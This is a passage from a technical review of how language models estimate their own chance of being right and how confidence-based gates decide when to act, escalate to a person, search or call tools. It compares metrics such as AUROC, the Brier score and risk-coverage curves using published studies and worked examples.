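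Their consistency test is also lenient. They fitted the thresholds to the decisions afterwards, separately for each level of accumulated profit, and almost any low threshold will fit a model that accepts nearly every contract. They also prompted the model to give its estimate and decision on the same line, which probably made the two agree more.

Some models learned to decide better. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as the series went on, down to about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve and its estimates fell only slightly, so the gain came from declining more contracts, using its existing ranking of them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and made roughly zero profit.

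The fitted thresholds for accepting a contract were above a 50% stated chance of success, which implies that the models were risk-averse. This caution partly offset their overconfidence. An external gate that applied the textbook threshold of 50% to the same estimates would have accepted more contracts and probably earned less.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 real software problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value, because their confidence also gradually increased on tasks they eventually failed. An agent that used this estimate to decide when to hand over a failing task would become less likely to hand it over the longer it worked.

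### Supplying the estimate and the cost

Researchers can test how a model uses an estimate by putting one in the prompt. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

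All eight models escalated less as the accuracy stated in the note rose, so the figure influenced their choices. But the accuracy at which a model escalated half its cases ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two others, so those two would tend to escalate even a prediction stated to be 100% accurate. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

They then told two of the models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate whenever their chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

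| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy note only | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| With the cost stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| With more reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| With both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

The second row is the best test of whether the models respond to costs, because the prompts for the first and third rows didn't mention any. Qwen barely responded to costs until it could also reason at length.

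Fine-tuning closed the rest of the gap. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen to copy the accuracy from the note, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. It then chose correctly in essentially every case, including on a film-recommendation task it had not trained on. Without the note, it made up an accuracy figure and was right about 84% of the time. The training therefore improved how Qwen used an estimate without improving the estimate itself. Applying the same calculation to the note outside the model would also give the right choice every time, without any training.

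### What stated confidence follows

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured a model's confidence separately from its decision to commit to an answer. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told it would later have a choice. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it or replied "I don't know".

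For four models without extended reasoning, confidence stated on a labelled scale predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. It predicted the model's later decision better, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. The probability of the chosen option predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted the later decision about equally well.

Part of the difference could arise because the model applies a threshold to its confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

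Stated confidence is related to action across questions, even though the models Wang and colleagues tested did not adjust to the penalty. But this link partly reflects a model's tendency to stick with an answer rather than evidence that the answer is right. An external gate that uses stated confidence may repeat some of the model's mistakes, so token probabilities are probably a better input where available.

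### Unneeded and missed tool calls

A model can call a tool when it doesn't need one, or fail to call one when it does. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a tool as unneeded if the model answered correctly without it in all ten runs, and as needed otherwise. The tool was a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch common misconceptions.

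They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether a tool was needed. They used the probe as an external gate to force or block tool calls. In the table, "never calling" is the error rate of a model that never uses a tool, which equals the share of questions that need one.

| Model and task | Missed calls (%) | Unneeded calls (%) | Wrong decisions, never calling (%) | Wrong decisions, gate (%) |
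|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5 | 38.2 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 17.9 | 13.2 | 26.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 30.1 | 8.4 | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 15.9 | 14.9 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

The gate results come from held-out questions, on which the models' own choices were wrong about as often as on the full sets. The gate beat those choices in all four cases. For Qwen on arithmetic, most of the improvement came from making fewer calls, since never calling would have cut the error rate from 41.7% to 14.4%. For Llama on arithmetic, never calling would have been slightly worse than the model's own choices, so the gate's gain came from choosing better which questions to call on.

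Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on that recognition. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gate. The probe was trained on labels showing where each model had failed, so it may extract information that the model never uses to estimate whether it needs a tool. If the probe is more accurate than the model's own choices, most wrong decisions will look like failures to act.

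When the researchers instead asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the replies were only weakly related to the actual need. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. The models' later actions mostly matched their replies, so the main problem in this version of the test was inaccurate estimates of need.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on final accuracy in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their 2,250 main test tasks ranged from sums that a model can do unaided to questions about invented facts that it can only look up. A probe predicted which tasks each of six models would fail without tools, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The gate then started the model's reply with a sentence saying whether the model needed a tool, and the model continued from there.

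In the study, telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced tool calls by an average of 0.46 per task and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The gate reduced calls by nearly the same amount, 0.48 per task, but lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. The prompt mainly changed how often the models called tools, while the gate also improved which calls they made. On the hardest tasks, accuracy fell by 11.1 points with the prompt and 0.8 points with the gate.

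Predictions were easier for the probe than they would be in most deployments, because it was tested on the same kinds of tasks it was trained on, and many were obviously easy or impossible. On tasks of medium difficulty, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91.

A model can correctly decide to use a tool and still fail to call it. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. It often wrote that it would call a tool without then producing a valid call. The Llama models also partly ignored the gate's opening sentence, and the gate worked properly only when it forced the format of the reply.

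### How much search agents search

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they properly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. When o4-mini was allowed up to 19 searches, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, while its costs kept rising and it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions.

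Searching too little also causes failures. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined eight agents on long research tasks and attributed 22.8% of failures to evidence the agent never found. The share was 29% to 33% for agents that searched little and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. The heavy searchers more often lost track of candidate answers or overlooked conditions in the question. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate agent made a median of 14 search calls and the least accurate made 33. The number of searches alone is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent recognises its limits.

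Newer models also make unneeded calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's tool calls did not cleanly separate cases where a tool helped from cases where it made no difference or did harm. Small changes to the prompt's format also changed how often the models in the study judged that they needed a tool.

### Training agents to search selectively

Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't reliably teach an agent when to search. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that agents trained this way sometimes skipped necessary searches or repeated the same query, and that these runs were less accurate.

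One remedy is to reward correct answers more when they use fewer searches. IKEA, a method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), does this using a balanced mix of training questions that the model can and cannot answer alone. The mix matters because a reward for fewer searches can lower the search rate without making the model better at choosing which questions to search for. R1-Searcher++, in the same survey, also trains the model to memorise facts it has retrieved. That reduces later searches by changing what the model knows rather than improving its estimate of what it knows.

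*SAAS* (2026) sets the penalty for searching question by question. During training, the agent attempts a question with and without search, and the comparison determines which searches to penalise. This is close to training on the benefit of help. The method repeats the comparison as training proceeds, because the agent may learn to answer questions that once required a search. It also teaches reasoning before it penalises searches, since an early penalty can lead the agent not to search even when it should.

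Other training methods aim to reduce wasted tool calls within a single run. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained agents that handle images and text, and a penalty cut repe

ated requests for the same evidence from 13.5% of calls to 1.0%. An agent can avoid repeat requests by checking what it has already retrieved, so the reduction doesn't show better self-knowledge. Calls to the wrong tool remained the most common kind of unnecessary call.

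Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use its confidence when deciding whether to call a tool. Sun and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xu and colleagues that trained a model to call tools only when its confidence was low, which roughly halved the number of calls. The tools in that experiment always returned the correct answer, so a call could never do harm. The lower call rate alone does not show that the model chose its calls better. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models for their own benchmark, first on 900 examples and then on 6,000, tool calls did not consistently fall. Their probe had needed only 900 examples and a few seconds of training.

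## Can one metric summarise the value of acting on a score?

No single metric summarises the value of acting on a score for every gate. Each metric depends on an assumption about how the operator will use the score, and changing that assumption can reverse the ranking of two scores.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, match metrics to decisions by asking whether the operator can decide each case separately or has a fixed quota, and whether the operator already knows the threshold or quota when choosing a score. In terms of a gate, their scheme looks like this:

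| What the operator knows | Each question decided separately | Fixed number of questions sent for help |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold or number | Net benefit (the value of the decisions at that threshold) | Share of errors among the questions sent |
| Only that it may vary | Brier score, log loss | AUROC |

Two invented scores show how far these metrics can disagree. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The narrow score is 0 for 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 0.75 for the other 80 answers, of which 60 are right. The broad score is 0.28 for 50 answers, of which 14 are right, and 0.92 for the other 50, of which 46 are right. In the table, loss is the average value per question lost by using a gate instead of making perfect decisions.

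| Measure | Narrow score | Broad score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| Loss when help is worth 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Loss when help is worth 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The broad score does better than the narrow one on AUROC and the Brier score, while calibration error can't distinguish them. But an operator whose help is worth less than about 0.47, perhaps because it is expensive, would do better with the narrow score.

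### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score s and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (s − y)²

The four answers used earlier to explain AUROC had scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the third was wrong. Their Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16)/4 = 0.175. Halving the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but raises the Brier score to 0.319. Giving every answer a score of 0.75 reduces the calibration error to 0, but the Brier score is then 0.188, slightly worse than the original.

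The Brier score also measures decision quality. Suppose help is worth t on every question, so the gate should use t as its threshold (t = r − c in the earlier notation). Keeping a wrong answer loses t, because the answer is worth nothing and help would have been worth t. Seeking help for a right answer loses 1 − t.

A wrong answer with score s passes the gate at every threshold from 0 to s, and the gate loses t each time. A right answer fails at every threshold above s, and the gate loses 1 − t each time. Twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is therefore

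wrong answer: 2 ∫₀ˢ t dt = s²

right answer: 2 ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²

These are the squared gaps for y = 0 and y = 1, so averaging them over all the questions gives the Brier score.

*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) includes this result in a general account of how metrics relate to losses. Flores and colleagues credit the result to Shuford and colleagues (1966) and its interpretation as an average over decision problems to Schervish (1989). Omitting the factor of two, as Flores and colleagues do, does not affect comparisons between scores.

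The derivation assumes that the operator takes the score at face value and sets the threshold equal to t. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption by comparing two classifiers. Classifier A has the better AUROC (0.791 against 0.671), and B has the better Brier score (0.231 against 0.328). The table again describes the comparison in terms of a gate, and its losses are averages over all values of t, doubled as above.

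| How the operator sets the threshold | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to t | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of questions sent for help equals t | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks the cases better, but its scores are poor probabilities. It does best when the operator uses only the ranking and worst when the operator relies on the score values.

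An operator who tunes the threshold avoids part of the loss included in the Brier score. In the five-group example used earlier to explain recalibration, the raw scores have a Brier score of 0.253. Of this, 0.080 is the average squared gap between each group's score and its accuracy, and recalibration or tuning removes it. The other 0.173, called the refinement loss, remains because each group contains both right and wrong answers. It equals twice the average loss when the operator uses the best threshold for every t. The refinement loss is therefore a better basis than the whole Brier score for choosing a score for a tuned gate.

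### Choosing which thresholds count

The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 1 the same weight. If an operator's help is always worth between 0.6 and 0.8, decisions at a threshold of 0.1 don't matter, but they still affect the score. Critics in medicine have also complained that no doctor would consider most of the thresholds the score averages over.

Flores and colleagues solve this by averaging only over a range from a to b that the operator considers plausible. Let clip(z) be z moved up to a if it is below a, and down to b if it is above b. Twice the average loss over the range is then

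[average of (y − clip(s))² − average of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

With a range of 0.2 to 0.4, the narrow score in the invented example has a loss of 0.120 and the broad score has a loss of 0.204, which is the reverse of their ranking by the full Brier score.

They found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer risk. Recommended thresholds for preventive treatment with the drug tamoxifen range from a risk of 1.66% to 3%. The team trained one model in the ordinary way and another with an internal threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the second model had a much worse Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263). Over the recommended range, it had the lowest loss of the four models they compared (0.000545 against 0.000662 for each of the others). Two of the other models had a higher AUROC, so choosing by AUROC would also have been a mistake.

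Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is also an average over thresholds, but it weights the loss at threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1. A wrong answer scored 0.99 adds 4.6 to the total before averaging, and one scored 0.9999 adds 9.2, while no answer can add more than 1 under the Brier score. This may help explain why the confidence tokens of Chuang and colleagues had the worst cross-entropy of the scores they compared but needed the least escalation. Their gate used a single tuned threshold, so a few extreme scores on wrong answers could greatly increase the cross-entropy without affecting many decisions.

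No weighting of thresholds removes the assumption that help is worth the same on every question. In the earlier 100-question example, the score that perfectly separated right from wrong answers could have a Brier score of 0, while the score that identified the fixable errors had a Brier score of 0.17 when perfectly calibrated. Yet the second score led to higher accuracy on the same budget.

### What AUROC leaves out

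AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a gate, this curve plots the share of right answers kept against the share of wrong answers kept as the threshold changes. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold calculated from costs will be in the wrong place. It also summarises performance across all thresholds, although a gate uses only one.

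The ROC curves of the two invented scores cross. The narrow score lets the gate keep every right answer while rejecting half of the wrong ones. The broad score lets it reject 90% of the wrong answers, but only by also rejecting 23% of the right ones. Suppose help gives a right answer 90% of the time, whatever the question, and the gate sends the lowest-scoring questions, breaking ties at random. The system's expected accuracy depends on the budget:

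| Questions sent for help | Narrow score, AUROC 0.75 (%) | Broad score, AUROC 0.83 (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78.0 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| 50 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 75.0 |

With a budget of 20 questions, the score with the lower AUROC gives a system that is better by 5.6 points. All 20 questions it sends had wrong answers, while the broad score sends an average of 14.4 with wrong answers and 5.6 with right ones.

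Crossing curves are probably common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, and similar curves usually cross. He cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best along the whole curve.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand's main objection is that AUROC judges different scores by different costs. Suppose an operator uses the best threshold for every value of help. AUROC then corresponds to an average loss over those values:

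average loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC)

Here p is the share of right answers. The weights in the average come from the score being judged. If the score is calibrated, the weight on each value of t equals the share of questions with that score.

In the invented example, using AUROC therefore amounts to evaluating the narrow score as if help were worth 0 a fifth of the time and 0.75 the rest, and the broad score as if help were worth 0.28 half the time and 0.92 the other half. The average losses are 0.12 for the narrow score and 0.08 for the broad one, matching the formula with p = 0.6. But the value of help depends on the helper and its price, so it should be the same for both scores.

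Hand proposed the H measure, which also assumes that the best threshold is used for each cost, but applies the same distribution of costs to every classifier. His default distribution gives most weight to costs near the middle of the range. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaces it with an asymmetric one for data with one class much larger than the other. Researchers can also supply their own distribution. Like AUROC, the H measure does not depend on the scale of the scores.

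Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the problem comes from assuming the operator always uses the best threshold. If the operator instead uses the score of a randomly chosen question as the threshold, regardless of how much help is worth, AUROC is again a linear function of the average loss, but the weights on costs are uniform for every score.

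This makes AUROC consistent, but the operator it describes oddly picks the threshold at random. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even a score that orders them perfectly has a doubled average loss of 0.25, because the threshold is often in the wrong place.

The rule in the last row of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' comparison sends a share t of the questions for help. This rule is more realistic, and it also makes AUROC a measure of average loss. Hand has accepted a version of this argument in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012). He and Anagnostopoulos agree that AUROC treats classifiers consistently when the operator has to select a set share of cases, as in medical screening or fraud detection. They still object that it treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they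 consider seldom, if ever, appropriate.

AUROC is therefore a reasonable first metric for comparing scores when a gate's budget is limited but the operator doesn't yet know how large it will be. If human experts can take between 10% and 20% of the questions, accuracy at those budgets is a better guide.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the whole trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. It plots risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions answered. Both invented scores have a risk of 40% at full coverage. At 80% coverage, the risk is 25% with the narrow score and 32% with the broad one. At 50% coverage, it is still 25% with the narrow score but falls to 8% with the broad one.

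Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where lower is better. The area has the same problem as AUROC. The broad score has a lower area than the narrow one, about 0.18 compared with 0.27, even though the narrow score is better for a gate that keeps 80% of the answers. The area also depends most on the highest-scoring answers, because they are included at every coverage level. The lowest-scoring answers, which a gate with a small budget would send for help, affect the curve only near its right-hand end.

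The curve leaves out what happens to the rejected questions. If help is right with probability r on every question, the operator can add this in:

system accuracy = coverage × (1 − risk) + (1 − coverage) × r

At 80% coverage with the narrow score, this gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78, which matches the table of budgets. If the helper does worse on the questions the gate sends it, r has to be its accuracy on those questions.

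### Calibration measured by its effect on decisions

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao et al., 2021) defines calibration in terms of decisions. Predictions are decision-calibrated if people who act on them can correctly estimate the loss they will incur. The guarantee covers a specified set of decision problems, such as all those with a limited number of possible actions. Decision calibration is most useful when there are many possible outcomes, because full calibration then takes an impractical amount of data. A gate needs much less data, since it predicts only whether an answer is right and chooses between two actions.

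*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines calibration decision loss as the largest gain that recalibration could bring in any decision problem whose payoffs stay within fixed limits. If this loss is near zero, nobody with such a problem can lose much by treating the scores as if they were calibrated.

In the five-group example, recalibration gained 0.04 per question with help worth 0.70. It would have gained 0.14 with help worth 0.55, the most it could gain at any fixed value of help.

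An operator can use these measures to judge how safe it is to calculate a threshold from costs. Like ordinary calibration error, they don't show whether the score is informative.

### Scoring tool calls by their utility

Two studies tested confidence scores on both calibration and the value of acting on them. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used three Llama models that generate calls to 50 software tools. Its method, MICE, extracts a draft of the call from each intermediate layer and measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A small classifier then combines these similarities with the model's raw confidence to predict whether the call is correct.

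They also introduced a metric called expected tool-calling utility. A correct call earns 1 point, a wrong call loses a set penalty, and making no call scores 0. The system makes a call only if its confidence is above the threshold that the penalty implies, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. The last column averages utility over thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999. These are the results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 750 test questions:

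| Confidence score | Calibration error | Utility, penalty 1 | Utility, penalty 9 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 | −0.458 |
| Raw confidence, recalibrated with a smooth curve | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error, but the random forest had the highest utility. Recalibrated confidence avoided the large losses of raw confidence, but at penalties of 1 and 9 it did no better than never calling a tool. For Llama 3 8B, the score with the lowest calibration error also had lower utility than the random forest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the random forest had the highest utility and tied for the lowest calibration error.

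The average utility is harder to interpret than the results at a single penalty. Utility here is the same as net benefit, which Flores and colleagues show equals a constant minus L(t)/(1 − t), where L(t) is the loss at threshold t. A loss therefore counts ten times as much at a threshold of 0.9 as at 0, and a hundred times as much at 0.99. This weighting explains much of the very low average for raw confidence, which was often high for wrong calls. Flores and colleagues think such an average has no clear meaning.

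Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use a different scale in *The ACUTE Protocol*. Their metric, EURO, compares a score's utility with the best and worst possible decisions at the same threshold. In the notation used for the Brier score,

EURO(t) = 1 − loss at t / largest possible loss at t

so perfect decisions score 1 and entirely wrong ones score 0. They then average this over all thresholds. If the model gets exactly half of its answers right, the largest possible loss is always 0.5, and the average is 1 minus the Brier score. At other accuracies the two metrics weight the thresholds differently. Average EURO is therefore a close relative of the Brier score, with the same reliance on thresholds that an operator may never use. The value of EURO at a known threshold is more useful.

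ACUTE itself is a set of classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The results below are for Qwen3-30B on 1,000 tool-calling questions:

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Average EURO |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.261 | 0.510 |
| Isotonic regression on raw confidence | 0.021 | 0.795 |
| Platt scaling of raw confidence | 0.025 | 0.788 |
| ACUTE, summary of all layers | 0.027 | 0.868 |
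| ACUTE, one late layer | 0.063 | 0.872 |

The score with the highest utility had three times the calibration error of isotonic regression. Its small lead over the summary of all layers may be due to chance, because the team reported the best-performing layer from the last third of the model. But both versions of ACUTE were well ahead of the recalibrated scores. On summaries of scientific papers, where no method predicted correctness well, all the methods except raw confidence scored between 0.776 and 0.785.

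In the tool-calling test, two ways of recalibrating raw confidence were hardly more useful than giving every answer the same score. Averaged over the models, their EURO was about 0.78. A constant score equal to the accuracy in the training data had an average EURO of 0.777 and a calibration error of 0.001.

Recalibrating ACUTE's own scores usually lowered their calibration error and slightly raised their average EURO. The theory predicts this for a metric that treats scores as true probabilities, but the gain would disappear for an operator who tunes the threshold.

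## Which evaluation better tests self-knowledge?

Intrinsic evaluation tests self-knowledge better because it examines the model without the helper. But neither kind of evaluation can show by itself whether a score reflects which questions a particular model can answer or only how hard the questions are. A score that tracks only difficulty can have a high AUROC and also improve a gate's decisions.

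Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of question, and a model gets 95% of the first type right and 5% of the second. If every question of the first type is scored 0.95 and every question of the second is scored 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.95. If help is right 85% of the time on both types, a gate that sends only the second type for help reaches 90% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for sending the same number of questions at random. But anyone who can tell the two types apart and has seen the model's past results could assign these scores, and they don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either type.

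A model's low confidence on a question that every model gets wrong may reflect self-knowledge, but such questions can't show that it does, because a model that judged only the question's difficulty would also have low confidence.

### The case for each evaluation

A model's self-knowledge should not change when an operator replaces the search component, but downstream results do. For example, the headroom that Dong and colleagues found on TriviaQA depended heavily on where the passages came from. In Lee and colleagues' document-search experiment, the models' confidence scores were informative, but there was almost no headroom, so someone who looked only at the gate might have concluded that the models had no self-knowledge.

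A downstream gain can also come from something other than the score, such as the two-step prompting in Sah and colleagues' gates. Researchers can address most of this problem by holding the helper and the procedure fixed and comparing the gate with a matched random baseline. Even with these controls, a better score can't produce a downstream gain if there is no room for improvement.

The argument for downstream evaluation is that a score can look good and still be useless for decisions. In the earlier 100-question example, a gate using a score with an AUROC of 1.0 sent the helper exactly the questions that the helper couldn't answer. The best reply is that this is not a failure of self-knowledge, because the model correctly identified the questions it would get wrong and had no information about whether the helper would get them wrong too.

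That reply seems right for the narrow question of whether a model's self-knowledge is accurate, but an operator choosing a score to deploy needs a downstream test. Intrinsic results also depend on which questions the researcher includes. Adding very easy and very hard questions to a test will raise AUROC without any change in the model, so an intrinsic test of self-knowledge needs a control for difficulty.

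### A simple rule that matched semantic entropy

Pishehvar and colleagues initially accepted a positive result that problem difficulty later explained. They wrote 96 chained arithmetic problems with varying numbers of digits and operations, and semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors well in two runs. They then scored each problem by multiplying its digit count by its operation count, both of which a short text-matching rule can extract from the question. The table compares this score with semantic entropy on these problems and on two samples from GSM8K.

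| AUROC for the small model's errors | Synthetic, run 1 | Synthetic, run 2 | GSM8K, 250 questions | GSM8K, 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| Difficulty | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

The two synthetic runs differed only in their sampled answers, so sampling alone can change semantic entropy's AUROC by about 0.04. Neither difference between entropy and the rule is larger than that. Sampling ten answers per problem and comparing their meanings with a second model showed no advantage over the rule, which needs almost no computation.

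A downstream test would not have revealed this. The best gate on these problems beat random escalation by 7 points, and a gate using the rule would presumably have done about as well.

On GSM8K, semantic entropy outperformed difficulty by 0.22 and 0.24. The measure of difficulty was the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which a router would not have in practice. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens failed the same control, with an AUROC of 0.647 on the larger sample.

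This kind of control depends on how well it measures difficulty, and whether another model gets the question right is probably a better measure than the number of lines. The published results imply that the large model's correctness predicts the small model's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.72. Semantic entropy scores well above that, so some of its signal on GSM8K is probably specific to the small model. Results from several other models would make a stronger control than one answer from one model.

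Difficulty also explained a promising result from the team's method of looking up similar stored questions. The method predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic but 0.518 on GSM8K. Synthetic problems with similar wording had similar difficulty, and a problem's neighbours predicted its difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.98. On GSM8K the correlation was 0.23. The team ran this check on the synthetic problems first and correctly predicted that the method would fail on GSM8K.

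### Predicting errors from the question alone

Factual questions also contain clues to whether a model will get them right. A guess at a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and a model may be strong in science but weak in history. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how much such clues reveal. It used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which can represent a question's type and subject but is too small to hold many facts. A classifier given only the encoder's output, with no input from Llama 3 8B, predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

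They compared this with a classifier that used Llama's internal activations, before and after removing some of the clues. For ParaRel and Explain, they trained and tested on different subjects. For Mintaka, they also removed questions with only two possible answers.

| Dataset | Encoder, original | Llama's activations, original | Encoder, clues removed | Llama's activations, clues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
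| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two classifiers as the contribution of self-awareness, and conclude that it is larger once the clues are gone. The difference doubled on ParaRel, from 0.06 to 0.13, but hardly changed on Mintaka and fell by more than half on Explain, from 0.15 to 0.07. It may also overstate self-awareness. A larger encoder might detect obscure subjects that the small one misses, and that would be information about the question rather than about Llama.

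A simpler confidence score, taken from the first answer token, was less sensitive to the clues. When the team told Llama to answer in one word, this score had an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka with the clues removed. Both figures are slightly higher than on the original data and higher than those for the activations. The activations hold far more information, but a classifier can also learn the question's subject from them.

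### Gates that use only the question

Mallen and colleagues had already shown, using Wikipedia page views, that a gate can work without looking inside the model. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested 27 external features in seven groups. They used the same Llama model and the same six datasets as Moskvoretskii and colleagues, so their gates can be compared with the uncertainty gates described earlier. They conclude that external features can match uncertainty scores.

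On SQuAD, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, this mostly means that both kinds of gate match always retrieving. Two of the seven groups also go beyond the question. One uses the retrieved passages, and another uses ratings of how much the model knows about each person, place or thing, which the model gave in advance. For the other five, the table gives the gain over a matched random baseline on the two datasets where uncertainty gates had made real choices:

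| Features | Natural Questions: share retrieved (%) | Gain (points) | TriviaQA: share retrieved (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in a knowledge graph | 87 | 0.1 | 32 | 0.8 |
| Popularity | 92 | 0.6 | 15 | 0.0 |
| Frequency in a text collection | 96 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Question type | 88 | 0.6 | 29 | 1.2 |
| Question complexity | 100 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.3 |

The five uncertainty scores examined earlier gained 0.8 to 3.7 points on Natural Questions and 1.1 to 2.2 on TriviaQA. So the model's own uncertainty seems to add some information to these features, although most of the differences are small for samples of 500 questions. An operator might still prefer the question-only gate because it calls the language model only once per question.

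Marina and colleagues also found that combining the two kinds of feature did not help, and that on TriviaQA the uncertainty scores correlated strongly with several of the question features. Apparently, the question itself provides some of the information in an uncertainty score.

### Predicting another model's errors

If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by fine-tuning Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

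These two figures are only weak evidence against self-knowledge. Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would have been about as accurate as either model. When the predictors also had the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models because it had more knowledge of the material.

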